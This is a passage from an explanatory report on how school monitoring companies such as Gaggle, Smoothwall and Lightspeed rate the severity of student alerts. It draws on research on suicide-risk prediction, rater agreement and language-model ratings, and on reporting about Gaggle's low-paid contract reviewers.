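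Gaggle's tiers have also appeared in more than one form. *Gaggle* (2021), an overview from the Wake County Public School System in North Carolina, has a chart headed "Possible Student Situations" that includes thoughts of self-harm, depression, any drug use, and any swearing that does not come from a published work. Gaggle's undated rubric classes suicidal thoughts without an imminent threat as only questionable content, and swearing as a violation. If the Wake County chart is read literally, a swear word would prompt a phone call to the school. The district may only have meant to list what Gaggle looks for, but parents could not tell that from the chart.

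Published totals also depend on definitions. In a letter to three US senators, Gaggle (2021) reported more than 235,000 alerts in the past year about children who seemed to be considering suicide or violence. On its website, Gaggle says its alerts helped save 1,408 students who were attempting or planning suicide in the 2020–21 school year. The first number is about 167 times the second, partly because it includes violence and partly because considering suicide is much more common than planning it. If Gaggle changed what it counts as planning, the number of students it says it helped save would change, even if students wrote the same things.

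### One message on three scales

In an invented example, a 14-year-old boy writes to a classmate in a school chat, "say that again and I'll put you in hospital". The table shows how three cases would be rated under the published definitions: this message alone, the same threat repeated over a week, and a single threat followed by a claim that he has a weapon in his locker.

| What the boy writes | Smoothwall | Gaggle | Lightspeed |
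|---|---|---|---|
| One threat | Level 4 | Questionable content | Low, medium or high |
| The same threat three times in a week | Level 5 | Questionable content | Low, medium or high |
| One threat, then a claim to have a weapon in his locker | Level 4 | Questionable content or possible student situation | Imminent |

Repeating the threat raises its severity on Smoothwall's scale but not on Gaggle's or Lightspeed's. Gaggle's definitions for violence depend on evidence that the threat is imminent, which repetition alone does not provide. None of Lightspeed's four qualifiers mentions repetition, though its specialists might still move the alert from medium to high.

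The weapon makes the biggest difference at Lightspeed, where access to one is a qualifier for an imminent threat. At Gaggle, the reviewer must decide whether a weapon in a locker makes the threat imminent, and the company's rule to err on the side of caution favors the higher tier. Smoothwall's later violence scale still puts a single threat at level 4. Under its wording on weapons, the boy would have to make such threats frequently to reach level 5.

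How a school hears about a message doesn't always depend on its level. Smoothwall's reviewers have to phone about a threat of violence even if it is below level 5, so they would call about the first message. Under Gaggle's rubric and Lightspeed's rules, the school would get an email. A school that moved from Smoothwall to Gaggle could get fewer calls about fights even if its pupils threatened each other as often as before.

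These ratings follow the published wording, but a real reviewer may depart from it. Smoothwall's *About Risk Categories* describes the categories as "guidance" on when to log an item, send an email or make a call.

### What the provider controls

The provider defines the severity tiers and sets the machine ratings that determine whether a reviewer sees an item. It can also change which content its reviewers read. Smoothwall stopped reviewing low-level sexual content and offensive language in February 2026. In the release note, it did not mention any setting that would let a school keep the human review.

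Gaggle's reviewers also influence what the software flags. Gaggle said in a 2021 letter that it trains its models on items its reviewers have labelled as either concerning or not relevant. A training set averages 45 million items, and Gaggle tests each new model on another 25 million. It updates the models every four to eight weeks, so what the software flags can change several times in a school year while the rubric stays the same. The labels Gaggle describes have only two values, so they can be used to train the software to flag items, but not to distinguish questionable content from a possible student situation.

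### What the school controls

With Smoothwall, schools make most of their choices in the alerting profile. Besides the email levels, they can choose an age range for each profile (4 to 10, 11 to 16, 17 to 18, or adult) and the order in which reviewers telephone staff. A school can switch off emails for a whole category, but the alerts still appear in the dashboard.

A school can use these settings to watch some pupils more closely than others. Smoothwall's *Guidelines for Custom Alerting Profiles in Monitor* suggests putting vulnerable students in a separate group, with a lower age range and, if the school wishes, alerts about lower-risk items. A 16-year-old could then have the settings that Smoothwall designed for a much younger child. The definition of each level stays the same, but the school may receive alerts about this pupil's messages that it would not receive if a classmate had written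 them.

The severity level that triggers an alert can also differ by staff role. In a sample configuration from Linewize, the coordinator for younger students gets emails at level 3 and above in almost every category. The principal gets them only at level 5, and only about sexual content, grooming, terrorism or extremism, and vulnerable people. IT staff get no emails.

Schools that keep the default settings accept the provider's judgement about when to contact them, and the defaults vary. Emails about grooming begin at level 4 on Smoothwall's help page about profiles, a higher level than in Linewize's guide for either primary or secondary schools. A school that resets its profile should therefore check which levels it gets.

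Gaggle lets schools set their own procedures for emergency contacts, and it will create extra filters if a district reports slang that its students use. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*, administrators in Lawrence, Kansas, worked with Gaggle to set the software's parameters before the system went live.

Districts can differ in how they handle violations, Gaggle's lowest tier, which can include swearing. In Lawrence, the system records violations for possible later review but does not send alerts. Brown Deer Schools, a district in Wisconsin, tells students that their first two violations will bring a warning and a third will have a further consequence.

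According to Lightspeed Systems' help pages, customers decide whether human review continues outside school hours. Districts also decide what each tier requires of their staff. In Batavia, Illinois, BPS101's proposed *7:190-AP8 Lightspeed Alert Response Procedure* states that low and medium alerts may provide helpful context but "do not require action". High alerts need a timely review by the principal or someone the principal appoints.

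Unlike Lightspeed, the Batavia procedure describes imminent alerts as verified indicators of immediate danger and includes sexual exploitation, which is not one of Lightspeed's four qualifiers. But Lightspeed's specialists decide which alerts count as imminent, regardless of the district's wording, so a principal who relies on the procedure may expect a call that Lightspeed doesn't make.

Under the Batavia procedure, Lightspeed's tiers also determine whether anyone has to act on an alert. The principal must look at a high alert by the end of the school day, or on the next school day if it arrived out of hours, but no one is required to act on a medium alert. Lightspeed does not publish a definition that distinguishes the two tiers.

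### Who wrote the definitions?

There is no documentation that a clinical or safeguarding body helped write any of the three scales. Gaggle and Lightspeed credit outside experts with providing training, but not with setting their tiers. Gaggle told the senators that its reviewers' supervisors had received training from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, among others. Lightspeed Systems' *Lightspeed Safety Specialists* describes training from experts in threat assessment and suicide prevention.

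A safeguarding body helped shape what Smoothwall looks for. Smoothwall's *Monitoring for Schools Provider Response 2025* (2026) is a form in which the UK Safer Internet Centre lists types of content that monitoring should cover, including material that promotes suicide, and Smoothwall explains which of its categories would pick up each type. This gives schools some assurance that the company has not left out a whole subject, but not that the line between level 2 and level 3 is in the right place.

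Lightspeed's qualifiers resemble those in ordinary threat assessment. The University of Arkansas at Little Rock describes a low-level threat as vague, indirect or lacking in detail, and a medium-level threat as more direct and concrete. Specific details and planning make a threat more serious on both scales. Lightspeed may have drawn on this kind of work, but it does not identify a source.

GoGuardian makes the clearest claim of expert involvement. In a press release on the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's website, GoGuardian (2019) said it developed Beacon with mental health and suicide prevention experts. That claim covers the product as a whole, and the school decides the risk level.

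Clinicians may have helped with the other scales without public credit. Gaggle says that its team includes social workers and therapists, who could have advised on the rubric. *Responding to Suicidal Content Online* (2021), a guide from Britain's National Suicide Prevention Alliance for people who run online communities for adults, does say that experts and people who had sought support online contributed to it, and it lists the collaborators. A school could reasonably ask its monitoring provider for the same information about its scale.

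### Where to set the cut-off

When a school chooses the severity level that triggers an email, it has to balance the risk of missing pupils who need help against the staff time spent on alerts that need no action. A lower cut-off catches more of these pupils but can overwhelm staff with unnecessary alerts.

Suppose a school's software and reviewers produce 100 items in a month, each about a different pupil, and 18 of those pupils need help. The table shows what happens as the school raises the cut-off. The numbers are invented.

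| Emails begin at | Emails sent | Pupils who need help among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 100 | 18 | 18% | 100% |
| Level 3 | 40 | 15 | 38% | 83% |
| Level 4 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 56% |
| Level 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 22% |

Lowering the cut-off from level 4 to level 3 brings 25 more emails and finds 5 more pupils, or one for every 5 emails. Lowering it to level 2 brings another 60 emails and finds 3 more pupils, or one for every 20. Some schools would gladly read 20 emails to find one pupil in trouble, but others don't have anyone with the time. A person who has to read too many emails may also start to skim them, and the 100% recall in the top row assumes that somebody reads every email properly.

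Staff can still find pupils below the cut-off in Monitor's dashboard, but a school that raised its cut-off because it was short of time may not look there often.

ManagedMethods' *Details* describes the same trade-off in a simpler system. The company scans school files and emails for keywords and lets the school choose one of three settings for self-harm. The broadest setting flags a document that contains enough words from a long list, many of them common. The middle setting flags listed words only if they appear close to words such as "I" or "me", and the strictest looks for phrases directly associated with self-harm. ManagedMethods warns that the broadest setting produces the most false positives and that the strictest may miss risks the others would catch. It suggests trying all three. This shows a school how many false alarms each setting produces, but not how many pupils at risk it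 misses.

Gaggle went live in the Lawrence school district in November 2023. In less than four weeks, it made 408 detections, 188 of which became alerts. About 95% of the alerts were for questionable content, and only nine were in the most urgent tier. Some of the less urgent alerts were about college essays in which students described their struggles. The superintendent, Anthony Lewis, apologised to staff for alerts that arrived outside working hours, but he believed the system had saved some students' lives.

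If Lawrence had asked for alerts only from the most urgent tier, it would have received nine instead of 188. It would not have been alerted to students with suicidal thoughts but no imminent plan, whom Gaggle's rubric puts under questionable content. A much lower cut-off would have produced too many alerts to manage. The district's previous filtering system, which it kept running alongside Gaggle, matched keywords without context and produced 546,572 detections over the same period, about 2,900 for every Gaggle alert.

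The right cut-off therefore depends partly on how much help a school can offer. A school with two counsellors and a long waiting list gains little from an extra 60 emails a month. Amelia Vance of the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, told Education Week (2021) that schools should not monitor for self-harm at all unless they have "robust mental-health resources".

Schools can also delay some alerts instead of dropping them. Lewis suggested that some notifications could wait until the next working day. This would avoid waking anyone at night for less urgent alerts, but it is safe only if the reviewer has put each item in the right tier.

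## Can a reviewer judge severity reliably from a few lines of text?

Severity ratings are unreliable if two reviewers put the same message in different tiers, and invalid if the tiers have little to do with what happens to the pupil, even when reviewers agree. Nobody appears to have published a test of reliability or validity on real school alerts. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, crisis chat services and online forums, where researchers have tested ratings that resemble the monitoring companies' tiers.

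### Ranking urgency and predicting harm

A reviewer who puts one alert at level 5 and another at level 3 is ranking them so that the school knows which to deal with first. This is different from predicting, for example, that pupils at level 5 will probably attempt suicide. Because suicide is rare, a reviewer can rank pupils well and still predict badly.

*Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues, 2018) repeats a calculation that the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny used to illustrate the problem. Suppose 500 of every 100,000 psychiatric in-patients die by suicide, and a test correctly classifies 99% of those who will and 99% of those who won't. It flags 495 of the 500, but also 995 of the other 99,500, so its precision, the share of flagged patients who die by suicide, is only 33%. A more realistic test might catch half the cases and clear 90% of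 everyone else, which would give it a precision of about 2%.

Carter and colleagues pooled 70 studies of scales and biological tests that classed patients as high risk. On average, 5.5% of the high-risk patients later died by suicide and 26.3% later harmed themselves. In the best-quality evaluations, the self-harm figure was 16.1%, about the same as the usual repetition rate among hospital self-harm patients, so the high-risk label gave clinicians almost no new information.

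Machine learning has not solved this problem. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies and found precision between 6% and 17%. They report that the algorithms had classed as low risk more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital after harming themselves. They also calculated how a hypothetical algorithm would perform in different groups if it gave a high-risk result ten times as often to people who will come to harm as to people who won't.

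| Outcome | How common it is in a year | Precision of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving hospital following self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after leaving hospital following self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Monitoring software scans every pupil, so it starts near the top of this table. A pupil who writes about suicide is presumably at higher risk than one who doesn't, but it isn't clear how much higher.

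Some results for adolescents look better. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a pooled area under the curve of 0.84 for suicide attempts, which means a model would score an adolescent who went on to attempt suicide higher than one who didn't about 84% of the time. That is good ranking, but precision can still be low because the measure doesn't account for how rare attempts are.

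### The guideline against risk categories

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England. Its *Self-harm* (2022) tells staff not to use risk scales, or low, medium and high risk categories, to predict suicide or repeat self-harm or to decide who gets treatment. It tells them to ask instead what the person needs and how to keep them safe, now and in the longer term.

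The NICE guideline is partly for staff in educational settings. It covers people who have already harmed themselves, so it doesn't strictly apply to every pupil whose search sets off an alert. When a pupil who has self-harmed comes to a teacher, NICE recommends that the teacher deal with any immediate injury, get advice from a health or social care professional, make sure the pupil knows where to find support, and address any safeguarding concerns.

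NICE had little evidence for this advice. Its *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies, both of people aged 16 or over who had gone to hospital after self-harm. One compared emergency department staff with mental health staff, and the other compared psychiatrists with mental health nurses. Overall, neither study found that one profession was better at identifying who would self-harm again. The committee said it had drafted most of the recommendations from its own experience. Members had seen services withhold treatment from people who were not "high risk", and they worried that a fixed label would hide new dangers. They also thought non-specialist staff tended to look at risk separately from the rest of a person's life.

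Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that this is too little to support such firm advice. They note that NICE left out a large body of research on how accurately the tools predict. They accept that denying care to people with a low rating is a danger, but say no one has tested whether it happens more often with the tools than without them. Even so, they want researchers to check prediction tools on new patients and measure the tools' effects before services adopt them.

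People on both sides have an interest in the outcome. Fazel helped develop some of the prediction tools the article cites. Nav Kapur, a British suicide researcher, co-wrote both studies in NICE's review and the pooled analyses by Carter and Spittal. The criticism does more to weaken NICE's claim that risk categories cause harm than to weaken the case that they predict poorly. The pooled analyses are much better evidence of poor prediction than the two studies NICE used.

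A low cut-off doesn't solve the problem, because it produces many false alarms. *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide* compared four scales on 4,000 visits to English emergency departments after self-harm. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule identified 98% of the cases in which the patient self-harmed again within six months, but also put 85% of the other cases in the at-risk group. A modified version of the SAD PERSONS scale wrongly flagged only 10% of those other cases, but identified no more than 12% of the repeats.

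### When a low tier means no response

A monitoring company could reply that its tiers are meant only to set the order in which a school speaks to pupils, not to make predictions. A hospital sees a patient with chest pain before one with a sprained ankle, and nobody objects that this order is a poor way to predict who will die. If tiers are used only to set the order, most of the objections to risk categories no longer apply.

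This defence works only where every alert eventually gets a response. A low tier can mean that nobody does anything, as with medium alerts in Batavia, level 2 items at secondary schools on Monitor's default settings, and flags below the review threshold. The tier then determines who gets help, which is the use NICE warns against, before anyone has spoken to the pupil.

A school that leaves a level 3 alert until Monday is predicting that the pupil will be safe over the weekend. *Staying safe from suicide*, guidance that NHS England issued to mental health practitioners in 2025, warns that suicidal impulses can change within minutes. A rating from Friday afternoon may therefore be out of date by the evening.

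NHS England also describes a "low-risk paradox". About five people a day in the UK die by suicide while in contact with mental health services, and four of the five were rated low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England concludes that risk categories don't work, but the figure can't show this unless we also know how many patients were in each category. Suppose a service rates 9,500 patients as low risk and 500 as high risk, and 32 of the low-risk patients and 8 of the high-risk patients die. The low-risk patients account for 80% of the deaths, yet each high-risk patient was nearly five times as likely to die. The service could reasonably use these ratings to decide whom to see first, but not whom to see at all, because seeing only the high-risk patients would miss 32 of the 40 who died.

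NHS England suggests that practitioners tell colleagues how concerned they are and over what period, as in "I'm very concerned about their safety today". A reviewer could write a similar sentence in the note accompanying an alert. The school would learn more from it than from "level 4", and would be less likely to mistake it for a measurement of the pupil's risk.

### What a threat assessment team knows

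American schools often use low, medium and high categories for threats of violence too, but the people choosing the category have much more information than someone reviewing an alert. A school threat assessment team usually includes an administrator, a mental health professional and a police officer. The team talks to the student and to witnesses, checks records and asks about access to weapons before deciding how concerned to be.

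The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *BTAM Team Classification* (2024) is a form for recording that decision. The team must write down its reasons, and the form warns that only people with training or experience in threat assessment should use it.

| Level of concern | What the team has concluded | Part of the response |
|---|---|---|
| None or low | Minimal risk, which existing support can address | Tell school leaders, contact parents, make a management plan and decide how to monitor progress |
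| Medium | Harm is possible if nobody addresses the behaviour | The same contacts, referrals where needed, and a team member to monitor the student |
| High | A risk of serious harm, perhaps with continuing intent or efforts to obtain the means | Direct supervision until immediate concerns have passed, and possibly police or hospital |
| Imminent | An immediate risk of violence that needs containment | Police or hospital at once, and a lockdown if appropriate |

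Even the lowest level leads to a conversation with the parents and a plan. The team can also revise its rating later, and the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Level of Concern Reclassification* (2024) has spaces for several later ratings, each with a date and a reason. A monitoring company's reviewer, by contrast, rates the item and moves on to the next one.

Another widely used approach, which the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues developed at the University of Virginia, separates transient threats from substantive ones. A transient threat is a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger with no lasting intention to hurt anyone, and the student can usually resolve it by explaining or apologizing. A substantive threat expresses a continuing intention to hurt someone. If the team can't tell which kind a threat is, they treat it as substantive.

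Whether the earlier example, "say that again and I'll put you in hospital", is transient depends largely on what the boy says when staff ask him about it an hour later. The reviewer can't ask him, so they would have to follow the rule for doubtful cases and treat almost every threat as substantive. The school would then get many urgent calls about arguments that were already over.

Despite the extra information, a threat assessment team is not good at forecasting violence, because serious school violence is even rarer than suicide and the same arithmetic limits precision. The team's advantage is that it can find out what is going on, respond, and check whether the response worked.

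### Do people give the same post the same rating?

The simplest measure of agreement, how often two people give the same rating, can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two reviewers each read 100 flags and call 10 of them urgent, but only 5 of their choices overlap. They agree on 90 of the 100 flags. If each had picked 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.44. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle and can handle more than two raters. Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.8 as the threshold for a reliable rating.

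Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, asked people to rate the suicide risk of users of a Reddit forum for those struggling with suicidal thoughts as none, low, moderate or severe. Four specialists in suicide risk rated 245 users, with an average agreement (alpha) of 0.81. Two of them had detailed instructions about what to look for, such as hopelessness, feeling like a burden, access to means, and isolation. They agreed more closely (0.84) than the two who relied on their own training (0.77).

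Paid online workers also used the detailed instructions and had to pass a test on seven clear examples, but the reliability of their ratings was only 0.55. The table compares their collective ratings with the specialists' ratings of the same 245 people.

| Specialists' rating | Workers: none | Workers: low | Workers: moderate | Workers: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (36 users) | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
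| Low (50) | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| Moderate (115) | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe (44) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 |

The workers matched the specialists on 123 of the 245 users, about half. They were more than twice as likely to rate someone too high as too low. They caught most of the severe cases, but the specialists agreed with only 34 of their 96 severe ratings. If a school received urgent calls based on these ratings, nearly two-thirds would be about cases less serious than the caller believed. The workers' ratings would also have put two of the users the specialists considered severe in the lowest two tiers.

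Good instructions evidently help, but they didn't bring untrained people up to the level of specialists, which matters for a company deciding whom to hire as a reviewer. The study may also overstate how well a specialist could judge school alerts. Every user in it had posted in a forum about suicide, so the raters knew the subject in advance. They read up to five posts at a time, with averages of between 175 and 281 words. A school reviewer may have only a six-word search, and most of what the software flags has nothing to do with suicide.

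*Beyond the Flag* (2026) reports even closer agreement among clinicians. Three raters independently put 20 posts into four tiers, with kappas between 0.94 and 0.96. The researchers used a version of kappa in which a one-tier disagreement counts only a ninth as much as a three-tier one. Each pair of raters disagreed about two or three of the 20 posts, always by a single tier. Such disagreements barely lower kappa, but in a monitoring system one tier can be the difference between a telephone call and an email. The sample is also tiny. One person rated the other 496 posts in the collection, and nobody checked those ratings.

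Neither study followed the writers to find out what happened to them. Both treated the specialists' opinion as the right answer, so the results are about reliability and don't show whether the ratings matched the writers' actual risk. Rating text also can't help a pupil who is at risk but writes nothing about it.

### Young people's messages and language models

For adolescents, the most detailed figures come from krisenchat, a German crisis chat service for people up to age 25. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), four trained psychologists from the service rated 100 female users aged 14 and over. They answered 16 questions about each user, on topics such as hopelessness, recent losses and suicide plans, and the total score determined the risk level. The researchers gave the same questions to Mixtral, an openly available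 language model, with and without worked examples.

| Risk level | Agreement among psychologists (alpha) | Cases the model found, with examples | Cases the model found, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 50% | 93% |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 42% | 25% |
| High | 0.63 | 48% | 5% |
| Very high | 0.76 | 31% | 6% |

The psychologists agreed well about who was at low risk and much less about everyone else. With only 100 cases, the differences in agreement among the top three levels could be due to chance. These raters were better placed to judge than a school reviewer because they worked in suicide prevention, had practised together, and read each user's whole counselling history, which in the very high group typically included 370 messages from the user. They agreed completely about whether someone was hearing voices, but only moderately about whether someone was hopeless (0.62). A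 person either reports hearing voices or doesn't, but raters have to infer hopelessness. Much of what moves a message from one tier to the next in a monitoring system also has to be inferred.

Consistent ratings can still be inaccurate. With no examples and its randomness turned off, Mixtral gave identical ratings every time for the high and very high levels (an alpha of 1), but it identified only about one in twenty of the people who belonged in those levels. In one case, its output included the user's confirmation of having a suicide plan, followed by the conclusion that there was no explicit sign of current suicidal thoughts.

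Other comparisons have been closer. Thomas and colleagues cite work in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, identified 62% of people with a suicide plan, against 53% for clinicians. When clinicians identified someone, they were right more often (70% against 60%). *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review from June 2026, found that chatbots came close to clinical judgement at the extremes of risk but failed at intermediate levels. In one study it covers, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran it assessed, however acute the case.

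These models are all old now, and a current one would probably make fewer obvious logical mistakes, but it still couldn't supply facts that are missing from the text. People also seem to find the middle of the scale hard to judge, which is a problem for schools because they usually set the cut-off for sending an email there.

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* comes closest to what school monitoring software does, because the text is whatever the young person types. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether an entry contained suicide-related language, but not how serious it was. Without examples, the model struggled to tell suicidal language from signs of depression or anxiety, so they had to include eight labelled examples in the instructions. Smoothwall's reviewers face the same distinction when they decide whether a low mood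 at level 2 has become credible suicidal talk.

### What reviewers are likely to misread

Gaggle publicly defends human review by saying that people understand context. In *Unlocking Student Safety*, the company contrasts "Hit me with the next question", which is harmless, with "My mother hit me again", which needs an immediate alert. These examples are easy because each sentence contains its own context, but "My mother hit me again" could also be the opening line of a short story for an English class.

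Fiction and homework are hard to judge from a few lines because they may contain exactly the words a pupil in danger would write. The document's title or the rest of the page will often show what the text is. But a reviewer can't safely dismiss everything that looks like a story, since some pupils put real experiences into fiction. Schoolwork can also be true, as were the essays that set off alerts in Lawrence, Kansas.

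"I'm going to kill you" may be a joke between friends but a threat from a boy who has been following someone home. Under Linewize's policy on jokes about school shootings, the school judges the tone instead of the reviewer. Slang is even harder to judge because it changes quickly and can be local to one school. Pupils may have been using a new term for some time before a district reports it to its provider.

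Dialect can affect the rating even when the reviewer understands every word. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that people labelling tweets were less likely to call those in African American English offensive once they knew the writer's likely dialect or race. Reviewers who see only the text could likewise overrate the severity of a Black pupil's ordinary conversation. The effect on suicide ratings may be different, and researchers would have to test it separately.

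Pupils writing in a second language may produce alarming sentences by accident. A girl who writes "I want to finish my life here" might mean that she hopes to stay in the country. Translation can also hide a real warning by turning an idiom for suicide into something bland. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* notes that adolescents' suicidal communication can be indirect and depends on their immediate social situation, so reading it literally would be risky even in a first language.

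Asking a search engine whether they might be gay does not put a pupil in danger, but software that treats the word "gay" as sexual content could send the question to a stranger and then to the school. Gaggle removed terms such as "gay" and "lesbian" from its keyword list in 2023 after criticism. Bullies use the same words as insults, however, so a system that ignores them will miss some abuse. A reviewer who raises a false alarm can do lasting harm by revealing something the pupil had not told anyone at school or at home.

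### Do the companies' own reviewers agree?

No monitoring company seems to have published how often two of its reviewers give the same item the same tier, though one may have shared such a figure privately with customers. Gaggle's article on human review gives none. Gaggle's two-stage process produces two opinions on some items, but they don't test agreement because the second reviewer sees only what the first has passed along.

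A company could test this properly and cheaply by taking a few hundred old flags, removing the ratings, and having several reviewers rate them independently. The sample would need plenty of items from the middle tiers, some that reviewers had dismissed, and enough stories, jokes and messages in different dialects and languages to show where reviewers disagree. Schools could then ask for the results for each tier, because a single average can look excellent when most of the items are obviously harmless.

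## Who are the reviewers?

Monitoring companies usually describe their reviewers as trained experts. Job advertisements are often more informative, because applicants want to know the hours, pay and experience required. Some reviewers are former detectives or teachers who receive a salary and health insurance. Others are hourly contractors who work from home and whose contracts the company can end at any time.

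### School staff

A school that sorts its own alerts relies on people it has already vetted. Under statutory guidance in England, designated safeguarding leads (DSLs) should update their safeguarding training at least every two years, so they probably know more about child protection than many company reviewers. But reading alerts is only a small part of a DSL's job.

American districts choose a wider range of people. In Lightspeed Systems' *Meet Jason, Lightspeed Safety Specialist*, reviewer Jason Veselka says some districts give the work to teachers or coaches who are "already over-tasked". Lightspeed sells the alternative, but GoGuardian is also wary of this arrangement. According to GoGuardian's *Beacon 24/7 FAQ*, the people who take its emergency calls should be trained in the school's suicide prevention plan. Teachers and IT administrators typically aren't among them unless they have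 specific mental health training.

The Lawrence, Kansas, school district has used both kinds of reviewer. Its contract with Gaggle ended in summer 2025, and it switched to ManagedMethods. A district-level team now manages the alerts and contacts schools when necessary, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*.

### The 2022 investigation of Gaggle

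*Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives* (Keierleber, 2022), published by the American education news site The 74, is the most detailed account of company reviewers. Keierleber interviewed eight people who had reviewed students' material for Gaggle. He found that the company used as many as 600 contractors at a time and only about two dozen employees. Hundreds of the contractors earned $10 an hour on month-to-month contracts, with no health insurance.

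The contractors were the first of Gaggle's two reviewers, and employees on its Safety Team were the second.

None of the contractors Keierleber interviewed had worked in school safety, security or mental health. They came from jobs such as retail and customer service, and wanted remote work with flexible hours. They applied online and started without an interview, one of them about a week after applying. Megan Waskiewicz, who joined in January 2020, said a supervisor contacted her only once, to ask for her bank details. She looked the company up online because she wondered whether it was real.

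Training for contractors was a slideshow and an online quiz, which former contractors called "a joke". The paid online workers in Shing and colleagues' study had similar preparation and matched the specialists only about half the time.

Employees got more training but didn't necessarily find it useful. Molly McElligott, an employee for five months in 2021, had two weeks of training and said it left her and her colleagues "more confused than when we started". She also said managers judged reviewers' decisions by their own opinions of what was concerning. When she raised an alert about what looked like plans for a sexual meeting, a manager told her it was less serious than she thought.

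Contractors were under pressure to review 300 items an hour, and Waskiewicz, who stayed for about a year, knew she could lose the job immediately if she misjudged one. She sometimes worked from the top of the bleachers while one of her children played basketball, hiding the screen from other parents. She admitted that she was "sort of half-assing it" because the pay was so low.

Most of what the reviewers read was harmless. Conor Scott, who did the work while at college, said "99% of the time" the algorithm flagged things like pictures of sunsets and essays about the Second World War. Others remembered essays on *To Kill a Mockingbird* and large amounts of spam.

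Several of the former reviewers still believed they had protected children. McElligott once found a student's suicide note, and she valued hearing from schools that an alert was about a student they would never have suspected was struggling. Susan Enfield, a superintendent near Seattle, told Keierleber that Gaggle had saved lives in her district.

Eight former reviewers can't represent a workforce of hundreds, and people who disliked the job may be more willing to talk to a journalist. However, Gaggle confirmed that it used contractors and did not interview them. The reported quota is also plausible, because an older Gaggle advertisement in Rat Race Rebellion's *Help Keep Students Safe Online* listed a minimum of 250 items an hour for contractors.

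### Twelve seconds an item

A reviewer who checks 300 items an hour has 12 seconds for each, and one who checks the advertised minimum of 250 has a little over 14. Someone who reads 240 words a minute can read about 48 words in 12 seconds, with no time left to think about them. That may be enough time for a search or a single message, but former contractors also described reading long chat logs.

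Reviewers can take longer over difficult items if they hurry through the easy ones. One contractor, who spoke anonymously, told Keierleber he was relieved to see mundane chatter because it gave him more time for the items that needed it. For example, a contractor who dismissed 270 easy items in 8 seconds each would use 36 minutes of an hour, leaving 48 seconds for each of 30 harder items. This works only if the contractor can tell within 8 seconds which items are easy, and he may miss a mention of suicide in the third paragraph of a pupil's essay about a novel.

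Blackwell (2020), a licensed English teacher who reviewed students' material for Gaggle, describes a much slower process in *The Human Side of Gaggle*. She first checked whether the student had other flagged items, then looked up unfamiliar slang and memes, and sometimes asked colleagues what to do. She was often still unsure whether a student was joking, and left the decision to school staff who knew the student.

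Blackwell and Waskiewicz probably did different jobs. Blackwell's title was Safety Representative, which Gaggle's advertisements for contractors use for the people to whom contractors escalate items.

### How Gaggle defended the arrangement

Gaggle's main reply was that contractors made only the easiest decisions. Its spokeswoman, Paget Hetherington, called them "the very, very first pass" and said the job didn't really need training, because they sent anything that raised doubt on for further review. Jeff Patterson, the founder and chief executive, rejected the complaint that reviewers had too little time. He said some people need longer to make decisions and may not be right for the job.

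The first-pass argument makes sense for the items that contractors pass on, since a more experienced person then reads them, but not for the items they dismiss, which the second reviewer doesn't see. A rule to pass on anything doubtful works only if the contractor notices a reason for doubt. Former reviewers said they struggled even with a lingerie advertisement.

Patterson said there were too many contractors to interview them all, and that interviews might bias hiring. A third party ran criminal background checks on the contractors. These checks can exclude people with a relevant record, but they don't test whether an applicant can recognise a pupil in distress.

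Patterson also cited cost in his defence, saying that school districts have limited budgets and "there have to be some tradeoffs". Gaggle's own figures allow a rough test of this. Hetherington (2022), in *The Gaggle Safety Team*, wrote that more than 41 million items had needed human review in the 2020–21 school year and that the company served 5.5 million students, which is about 7.5 items per student. The table shows what the contractors' wages would total at $10 an hour for different review times per item.

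| Time per item | Wages per item | Wages per student per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 3.3 cents | $0.25 |
| 30 seconds | 8.3 cents | $0.62 |
| 60 seconds | 16.7 cents | $1.24 |

In its 2021 letter to three senators, Gaggle said it typically charged less than $6 per student per year. Reviewing every item for a full minute instead of 12 seconds would have cost about a dollar more per student. That is a large increase relative to the price, but some districts might have paid it if offered the choice. This estimate excludes the second reviewers, the software and all other costs, and Gaggle may not have had enough contractors to work five times as many hours.

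Schools could not easily weigh this trade-off because Gaggle said so little about it. In the letter, the company described a "highly trained content review team" without mentioning contractors. Patterson told Keierleber that Gaggle had not had enough time to answer the senators' questions and did not want to disclose proprietary information. Hetherington gave more detail in her post, published eight days before the investigation. She distinguished "hundreds of safety representatives" from a "core group of trained safety professionals", but did not explain how Gaggle employed either group.

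### Who reviews for Gaggle now

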